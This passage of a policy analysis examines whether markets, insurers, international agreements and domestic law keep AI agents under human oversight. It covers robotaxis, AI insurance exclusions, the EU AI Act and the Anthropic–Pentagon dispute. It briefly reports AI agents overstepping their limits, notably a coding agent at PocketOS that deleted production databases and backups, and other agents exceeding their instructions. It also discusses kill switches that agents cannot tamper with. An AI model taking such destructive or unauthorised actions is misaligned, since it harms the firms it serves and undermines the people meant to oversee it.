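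Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin, in June 2025, carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, but the company has since started to operate without one. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the robotaxis had nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers are estimated to crash once every 200,000 miles, counting unreported crashes. Nine crashes are too few for a precise comparison, and Tesla had redacted much of the detail. Human intervention did not always prevent crashes. Data released later show that at least two happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

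On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. They have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger can't take over in the usual way. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit has not stopped Tesla from operating the Cybercab.

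When Tesla's Austin cars had only a monitor in the passenger seat, its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area used human drivers, because California limits unsupervised driving. The rides were similar, and the difference in supervision came from state rules rather than rider demand.

The robotaxi precedent supports the view that careless firms can lose, but mostly where a regulator can see a failure and withdraw permission to operate. Robotaxi companies need permits in California and must report crashes to NHTSA. A firm that lets an agent write code or answer customers usually needs no such permit, and outsiders can't see most of the agent's mistakes.

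### How insurers act on deployers

Insurers could supply some of this pressure by refusing to cover firms that deploy AI carelessly, or by charging them more. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover an ordinary accident whether or not AI played a part in it, but insurers are now changing the wording.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy language for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* sets out their scope. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes a general liability policy's coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to a company's products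 and completed work. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG has asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans yet to exclude them.

By contrast, leading cyber insurers now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), though a policy that pays up to $5 million might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, used valid credentials to delete the production databases and their backups in nine seconds. No intruder was involved,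 so such a policy might not pay. The article warns that the more an agent does by itself, the less likely a policy is to cover the result.

This gives a deployer some reason to keep a person involved. National Law Review gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents a detail in a patient's record, after which the patient dies of a misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, the case is ordinary malpractice and the doctor's policy should pay. If the note triggered a prescription automatically, cover is in doubt. Because the policy pays when the mistake is human, the deployer benefits from having a reviewer even if that reviewer fails to catch errors.

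An insurer that wanted good supervision would have to check for it. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a client's AI models for weaknesses and assesses whether its risk management meets international standards, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It refuses some business, such as medical diagnostics. Other insurers are adding questions to their applications and special conditions to their policies, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes. Those conditions could include human review of risky actions. But a deployer could probably pass Armilla's checks with automatic controls and few human approvals.

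The earlier model shows why insurers need to check whether firms supervise their agents. Suppose a firm with assets of 300 gains 30 a year by dropping supervision, and its unsupervised agent has a 5% chance each year of doing damage of 1,000, for which the firm is fully liable. An insurer that covers the whole loss and can observe supervision would charge at least 50 a year more for the unsupervised agent, so the firm would keep its supervisors. An insurer that can't observe supervision must charge the same premium either way, so the firm would drop supervision and gain the 30.

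If the insurer excludes AI instead, the firm can lose at most its 300, an expected loss of 15 a year, so it again drops supervision. An exclusion therefore makes a rich firm more careful than a flat premium would, but it may not make a poor firm much more careful, and it leaves victims with less compensation.

An AI exclusion in an insurance policy can't influence a firm that hasn't noticed it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in saying so, because her company sells evidence for pricing AI risk. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, also warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether their policies cover AI.

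### The trade in controlling agents

Demand for ways to control agents is growing. Mint reports that companies which raced to let agents book meetings, fix code and pitch to clients are now rushing to control them. The large IT services firms Tata Consultancy Services, Cognizant, HCL Technologies and Tech Mahindra have each described agent governance as a new business opportunity.

This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it suggests that deployers find loose control costly enough to pay for a remedy. But these companies deployed the agents before looking for controls, which doesn't fit well with a slow handover based on proven reliability. Sellers' talk of an opportunity also doesn't show how much control their clients have bought. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* predicts that firms will eventually build monitoring, but leaves open whether they will start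 now or wait until a public failure forces them to.

It is also unclear whether they are buying human supervision. Mint describes the product as policing software. Such software might block actions outside an agent's permissions or send them to another AI or a person for review. If a firm replaces 20 reviewers with one employee who watches 500 agents on a dashboard, it has more control software but less human supervision. The same dashboard would add human supervision at a firm where nobody was watching the agents before.

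Replacement seems the more likely motive, because saving labour is much of the reason for using agents. Phil Dawson, Armilla's head of AI policy, told Newsmax that the "whole intent" of using advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight in decisions. Good software could still protect people better than tired reviewers, as long as it doesn't miss the same errors as the agent.

### Failures that the market doesn't punish

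Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the possible harms. They point out that a car crash can usually be traced to a fault and immediately damages the company's reputation, while researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect people. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

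Agent failures also differ in how easily a company can detect them and in who bears the loss. When the PocketOS agent deleted the company's databases, the company knew at once what had happened and suffered the loss itself, so it had strong reason to tighten control. But an agent that makes thousands of hiring decisions slightly worse might never cause an incident that anyone could trace to it.

Even a traceable failure may harm someone with no influence over the deployer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because an AI summary in Google's search results falsely reported a government lawsuit against it. In its complaint, the company estimates that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024, according to AI Central. The people who read the summary lost little, so they had no strong reason to leave Google, and any financial pressure has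 to come from a court. Delay can also protect a careless firm, since customers may reward its speed for years before anyone discovers a hidden security flaw.

Market pressure works least well against failures that hit many firms at once. Many deployers build on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could cause damage at thousands of companies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one faulty model. Infosecurity Magazine notes that some cyber insurers already exclude such events. Customers would also have few unaffected rivals to turn to. A deployer whose staff could catch the fault would benefit greatly when it occurred, but it would have to pay those staff for years beforehand while its competitors did without them.

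## What governments have agreed about human oversight, and what the agreement binds

Governments have agreed that humans should oversee AI, and the optimistic argument starts from that agreement. Rival powers have endorsed parts of it, and its wording has become more specific since 2019. But almost none of it is legally binding, and it gives a deployer little guidance on how closely to supervise an agent.

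### What the main texts say

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It recommends that everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including deployers, adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". Ministers introduced that wording in May 2024, replacing the original reference to a capacity for "human determination". They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

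An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment, not a legal one, and governments that adhere to it need only do their best to carry it out. China, India and Russia are not members of the OECD. But in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes all three, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation. The G20's principles predate the OECD's revision by five years, so they still have the older phrase about human determination.

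UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is also non-binding but has wider support. All 193 of its member states adopted it in November 2021, though the United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation accepts that people may sometimes hand control to an AI system because the system works better, as long as people make that choice and remain responsible for the result. It adds that, as a rule, they should not hand over decisions about life and death.

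The United States and China both signed the declaration from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reports that 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration, which lists "appropriate human oversight" among many matters for governments to address. The summit did not aim for binding regulation, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

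Even this loose kind of agreement did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a joint statement on AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Neither objected to human oversight. The American vice-president warned against excessive regulation, and the British government wanted more practical detail and more on national security.

These texts leave deployers wide discretion over how they oversee agents. Suppose the software company from the white paper stops having people read its agent's code but keeps activity logs and an off-switch. It could argue that it still has a "capacity" for oversight, "appropriate to the context", as the OECD asks. A critic could reply that nobody there would notice a security flaw in time to use the switch. The OECD's wording doesn't settle which of them is right, which supports Manheim and Homewood's complaint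 about the lack of a standard.

### Autonomy that agents earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is much more detailed. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including researchers at American and Chinese AI companies. Its organisers describe it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and no government has to follow it. Still, it is probably the best guide to what informed people in rival countries now mean by overseeing an agent.

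Its tenth principle, on human oversight, allows fewer approvals for reliable agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who led the work, write that greater autonomy is then "earned rather than granted by default". They point to Singapore's national framework for agents, which names four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and any limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, similarly asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it is on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

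Some good reasons for requiring fewer approvals have nothing to do with competition. Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation that users who see too many confirmation prompts start to approve them without looking. Anthropic's data on real use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. The Singapore document has a separate principle that operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, by means that the agent can't tamper with. People might oversee such an agent better if they had fewer approvals to give and considered each one carefully.

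However, the companies that supplied much of this evidence sell agents, and buyers prefer agents that interrupt them less. Principle 10 also doesn't specify how reliable an agent must be, or who should decide. Under it, developers should use performance data and deployers should match the checks to the risk, so firms that may be racing each other make both decisions.

A deployer may need a lot of data. If every task carries the same chance of a serious failure, it needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. For a rate below one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. It must also notice every failure, which gets harder once it has removed some of the checks. A new version of the model may behave differently enough that the count should start again. A firm whose rival has already relaxed its approval requirements could settle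 for 300 tasks without a serious failure, which only show that the rate is probably below one in 100, and say that its agent's record justified giving it autonomy.

So the principle is compatible with real oversight, but it doesn't protect oversight from competition unless someone other than the deployer sets the threshold. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governance lags behind the way firms grant and adjust agents' autonomy. They also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which found that more autonomous agents are harder to oversee casually and give users natural incentives to oversee them less.

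### How a non-binding text can change what a firm does

A promise between governments can still affect, in four main ways, a firm that has never read it. These change different quantities in the two-firm model.

National law is the most direct way to make the promise binding. A legislature turns it into a legal duty, and a firm that breaks it faces fines or damages, so the firm bears more of the harm it causes. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to override or stop high-risk systems. In a 2024 review, the OECD concluded that its Recommendation had become a significant and useful reference for national policymaking, though it was assessing its own work and may have been less sceptical than an outside reviewer.

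Governments are also large customers, and they can require human approval in their contracts. In the two-firm example, a firm that earned 100 a year gained 30 by dropping supervision. If 40 of its 100 came from government contracts that required supervision, it would lose more than it gained by dropping it, so it would keep its supervisors even if it never paid for any damage. A government can do this without a new statute, but it has to want supervision and check that it is getting it.

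Technical standards can turn a vague term into something an inspector can test. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, recommends running kill switches on a system separate from the agent so that it can't interfere with them. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. Once such a standard exists, an insurer can ask whether a client meets it, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. A shared standard may also make supervision cheaper, because suppliers can build one product for many customers.

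The similarity between the Chinese and Singaporean texts is some of the best evidence that competition will not undercut oversight. Bengio and colleagues find that American, Chinese, Singaporean and European frameworks are arriving at similar principles for agents, despite the rivalry between their governments. But these frameworks mostly concern the ability to stop an agent, which costs a deployer little, while employing enough people to know when to stop it costs much more.

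Reputation is probably the weakest route. A firm that publicly supports human oversight risks embarrassment if it is caught operating without it, but customers can rarely tell whether a firm's AI agents are supervised.

### Where the connection is missing

International law doesn't close these gaps. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that international law binds states, not companies, whose human rights commitments remain voluntary. A state arguably has a duty to take care that agents developed or deployed on its territory don't harm people in other countries. If it breaches that duty, it must stop the breach and repair the harm, so a government that let its firms run dangerous agents unsupervised could in principle owe compensation abroad.

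No central body enforces the duty, and divisions among the great powers often prevent the UN Security Council from acting, so enforcement depends on states and their own legal systems. *AI Agents & Global Governance*, an analysis by staff at the non-profit Partnership on AI, adds that these systems can conflict. Agents also make a claim harder to prove, because a state is usually responsible only for foreseeable harm and an agent may do something that nobody foresaw. The international agreement therefore adds little to the optimistic argument unless states give it effect in domestic law.

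Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, thinks that a binding agreement is close to impossible under current conditions. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to accept limits by treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Poorer countries depend on one or the other for technology, and many care more about access than about strict rules. The UN works by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to whatever nobody objects to. Chatham House suggests that durable rules may come only after a crisis.

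This analysis is persuasive about treaties on the most powerful models, but supervision of agents is in some ways easier to regulate. To check whether a bank's staff review its agent's payments, an inspector needs the bank's approval records, not the model's weights. A country could require such records without any agreement between the US and China. Their rivalry may still discourage such a requirement, because a government that fears falling behind will hesitate to slow its own firms. Chatham House describes the EU moving from safety towards "competitiveness" under this kind of pressure.

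It also reports that regulators mostly lack the staff and computing power to test advanced models themselves and rely on what developers tell them. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. That may be enough to check paperwork, but it takes specialists to check whether a reviewer would catch an agent's error.

### The disputes of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for such an agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve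 the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. The leaders' summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and these standards might influence firms sooner than the compact.

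His reason for urgency was a letter in which the institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also reported finding no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If that is right, an agreement to keep humans in control would commit governments to something nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

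The first guardrail nearly defines human oversight, and it would improve on the G20's 2019 principles. But the main worry behind the plan is AI that builds its own successors, and the duties to disclose risks and accept checks fall on developers. Even if every member signed a compact, it might have little effect on whether a company keeps its code reviewers.

It is also unlikely that every member will sign. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with the position of President Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A compact could go ahead without the United States, but it would leave out the country with the most leading developers. Britain's position has also changed quickly. Less than two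 years earlier, it had joined the United States in refusing to sign in Paris.

Five days before Burnham's speech, AI companies argued publicly about the same principle. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Mills cited a February statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains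 its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the full reply. Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society, which he calls a terrible idea, from AI that does whole tasks by itself, such as driving a car or writing software. He expects large benefits from the second kind but thinks companies may need to limit some uses, especially AI that builds the next generation of AI without meaningful human supervision.

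Anthropic's CEO also argues that rival companies' products don't differ materially from Anthropic's in how far they automate tasks, whatever slogans their leaders use. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) notes that this was his most significant public statement since the company's stock market debut the week before. He had an obvious interest in playing down the difference, but if he is right, it matters a good deal for adoption races. Leaders who all insist that humans must stay in charge of society can still compete to sell agents that need less and less supervision, because firms decide about supervision one task at a time.

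Anthropic's own use of Claude shows how hard it is to decide how much autonomy is too much. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that Amodei did not say when this process would become too autonomous. The percentage doesn't measure how carefully people review the code, so it is evidence of heavy automation but not necessarily of lost oversight.

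### Human control of weapons

Military use is the hardest test of the claim that there is a global consensus. A military that fields an unsupervised weapon bears few of the consequences when the weapon kills the wrong people abroad, and it could win by moving first.

Governments have accepted some general principles. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest case of the two main rivals agreeing on a limit, though both already had strong reasons to keep that decision away from a computer. The following month 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous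 weapons, and only Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. The resolution set up further talks but did not ban anything.

States have not accepted a treaty that requires human control of each attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) found no binding standards for how militaries design, test or deploy AI systems, although many such systems are already in service. One example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its targets. It has been widely used in Ukraine and can reportedly choose targets by itself.

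Governments can't agree on what they would be restricting, which is part of the difficulty. An American definition covers any system that can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention, and critics say this could include old naval mines. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations. That leaves out nearly every weapon that exists or is likely to exist soon, so a government that adopted this definition could support a ban without giving up anything.

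Simmons-Edler and colleagues also object to labels such as "human in the loop". The same drone may need a person's permission in one mission and attack by itself in the next. An AI system that only advises a commander may shape a decision to kill, but rules written for autonomous weapons would not cover it. A state could therefore report truthfully that a human approves every strike, even if AI does most of the deciding.

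Competition makes restraint harder still. Nobody knows how much AI weapons will matter in a major war, so policymakers may overestimate them to avoid investing too little, and their rivals may respond in kind. A race can also develop between agents already in use. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how one state's cyber agents might learn that more aggressive attacks work better, while another's learn that the best defence is to strike back. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, the agents could escalate a conflict that neither government intended.

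### "Any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, were in dispute over human control of weapons. Anthropic had provided Claude to the American military since March 2025 under a special usage policy. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

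On 26 February, Amodei (2026) defended both limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He argued that current AI is not reliable enough for weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, and that the guardrails such weapons would need don't yet exist. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon's position was that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how.

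The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should decide. Most people would not want a software company to have a veto over a country's defence, and Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the department. But the word "lawful" in the Pentagon's demand restricts it little when so little law exists. The Pentagon has had its own directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can rewrite that directive itself, but it needs a supplier's agreement to change a contract.

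When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic also stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, though Amodei (2026) stressed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it did not affect their other uses of Claude.

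The Pentagon had made the designations under two statutes, and the courts have so far reached opposite results on them. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless", and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations.

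Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Neither ruling decides how much control humans should have over weapons. A final victory for Anthropic would limit how the government can punish a supplier, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to buy AI on Anthropic's terms.

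The dispute shows that procurement, which could spread human oversight, can also work against it. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for insisting on a limit, and rivals without that limit could hope to take over the work. Amodei says that no other AI company refused as Anthropic did. The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon has fielded weapons without human supervision, since commanders can keep a person in the loop whether or not a supplier insists on it.

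The two sides disagree less about the principle than their lawsuits suggest. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence and offered to help make them reliable enough. This is the same idea as making agents earn their autonomy. But Mills reports that Amodei gave a different reason in a CBS interview that month, saying democracies may eventually need such weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. An adversary's decision to deploy a weapon doesn't make one's own more reliable. So even the developer that risked most to keep humans in control of weapons accepts that a rival's choice could be a reason to give up that control.

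## How domestic law makes an unsupervised agent costly

A deployer has to obey the law where it operates, whatever governments promise each other. Cihon names four bodies of existing law that could keep agents under human oversight: AI law, liability, consumer protection and computer crime. Some give firms a much stronger reason to keep human supervisors than others. The table adds data protection, which overlaps with AI law in Europe, and splits liability into two kinds.

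| Body of law | Who is bound | What triggers it | What a deployer could face | Does supervision lower the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI law (EU AI Act) | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Missing oversight, even if nobody is harmed | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, because supervision is itself the duty |
| Data protection (GDPR) | Organisations that use personal data | A fully automated decision with serious effects on a person | A fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Yes, if a person really decides |
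| Product liability | Manufacturers, importers and some sellers | A defect that causes injury or damages private property | Full compensation | Only by preventing the harm |
| Negligence | Anyone who owes others a duty of care | Harm from a lack of reasonable care | Compensation | Yes, by preventing harm and as a defence |
| Consumer protection | Businesses | Deceptive or unfair practices | Penalties, refunds and court orders | Partly |
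| Computer crime | Anyone who uses a computer | Access without permission, usually on purpose | Prosecution and sometimes damages | Usually |

### What the EU requires of an overseer

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* lists the main areas as critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, and the safety components of certain regulated products.

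Article 14 binds the developer, which the Act calls the provider. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what an overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of people's tendency to over-rely on its output, known as automation bias
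- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The list is demanding, but the developer must provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't require anyone to approve an agent's actions one by one. Article 14 comes closest to requiring such approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work. For other high-risk uses, it could be enough for a person to monitor the agent on a dashboard and have a button to stop it.

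Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*) and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if a risk appears, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). A firm that dismissed its overseers would breach these duties even if its agent never harmed anyone.

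myctrl.tools' *Human Oversight* gives the penalty as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These are maximums, and for a large company the higher one applies. Suppose a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could save €1 million a year by removing the people who oversee its recruitment agent. The largest possible fine is €60 million, so a one-in-60 chance of it each year would cancel the saving. A regulator might impose much less, but any fine comes on top of compensation. It could therefore make a firm keep supervisors who miss half of all failures, which compensation alone could not do in the two-firm model.

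The duties for most high-risk uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028. Even then, many agents will fall outside them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, agents that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but those that write code or process invoices usually aren't. The software company in the white paper's example would probably have no duty of oversight under the Act.

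Mondaq reports that Italy has made it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk AI system where this endangers life or safety, under a decree in force since 30 September 2026. Victims can also rely on a rebuttable presumption that the AI system caused their harm, and can claim directly from liability insurers. The new offence may have little effect until the EU's oversight duties apply.

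Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, as a refusal of credit might. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In most of these cases the person can still demand that a human intervene.

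Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a reviewer changes the legal position only if they really make the decision, because it then isn't solely automated. A reviewer who rubber-stamps the output doesn't have the same effect. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it. But the article protects individuals from decisions about them, so an agent that ships insecure code or ruins a supplier doesn't breach it.

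### When an agent counts as a defective product

EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026, but some don't look ready. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft law, though its government expected to meet the deadline. In late October, Germany had taken significant steps towards implementing the directive and Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in countries that miss the deadline they may have to rely on older national law for a while.

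The directive treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a victim must prove a defect and a causal link to the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and presume that its product was defective if the developer doesn't comply. The old directive still covers products that were on the market before 9 December.

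Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out that only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by an agent, and gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its client to bear an AI agent's losses.

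Under the directive, the developer pays in most cases. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own brand, or substantially modifies one and puts it back on the market, but not just for using one. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to build agents that are safe and easy to supervise, but gives deployers much less reason to supervise them.

American courts have yet to settle whether AI is a product. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in a Californian federal court over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company has asked the judge to dismiss them, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a static, tangible product. If courts accept this, victims will have to rely on other claims, chiefly negligence. The difference between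 product liability and negligence may be smaller than it sounds because, according to Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work*, American law now tends to judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

### Negligence and surprising harm

Advanced AI faces little regulation in the United States before release. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts, the judge-made law on compensation for harm, to govern most of its development until that changes.

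In an American negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. The breach must have caused the injury, through a link close enough for the law to recognise (proximate cause). Courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable when they consider duty, breach and proximate cause, so a defendant has three chances to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly gives a critical heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The family would argue that a scheduling agent can obviously harm patients by getting priorities wrong. The developer would reply that nobody could have predicted this particular chain of events. If the court frames the question as the developer does, the claim fails, and the agent's unpredictability shields the developer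 from liability.

The result may depend on the state. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, leaving it for juries to consider later. In most states, judges still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, usually by looking at the particular injury or risk. Only a handful of states consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created a general kind of risk.

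Many lawyers think that courts can manage this. Herbosch argues that developers and users can still be liable if they could foresee the category of harm. MacKenzie, a retired judge, writes in *AI Tort Liability* (2025) that existing negligence principles are fully capable of dealing with agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues add in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that agents have exceeded their instructions in so many published incidents that their unpredictability is now a risk deployers ought to foresee. This argument gets stronger with every reported accident, but it helps least when a new kind of failure first occurs.

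Abungu wants courts to settle duty by category, accepting that developers can foresee physical injuries from autonomous agents that malfunction, pursue the wrong goals or fall into the wrong hands. Juries would still consider the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a freakish accident need not lead to liability. Abungu argues that developers choose to make agents opaque and independent because this improves performance, so they shouldn't benefit from the resulting unpredictability. The same argument could apply to a deployer that switches off approvals, although Abungu writes only about developers and personal injury.

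Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

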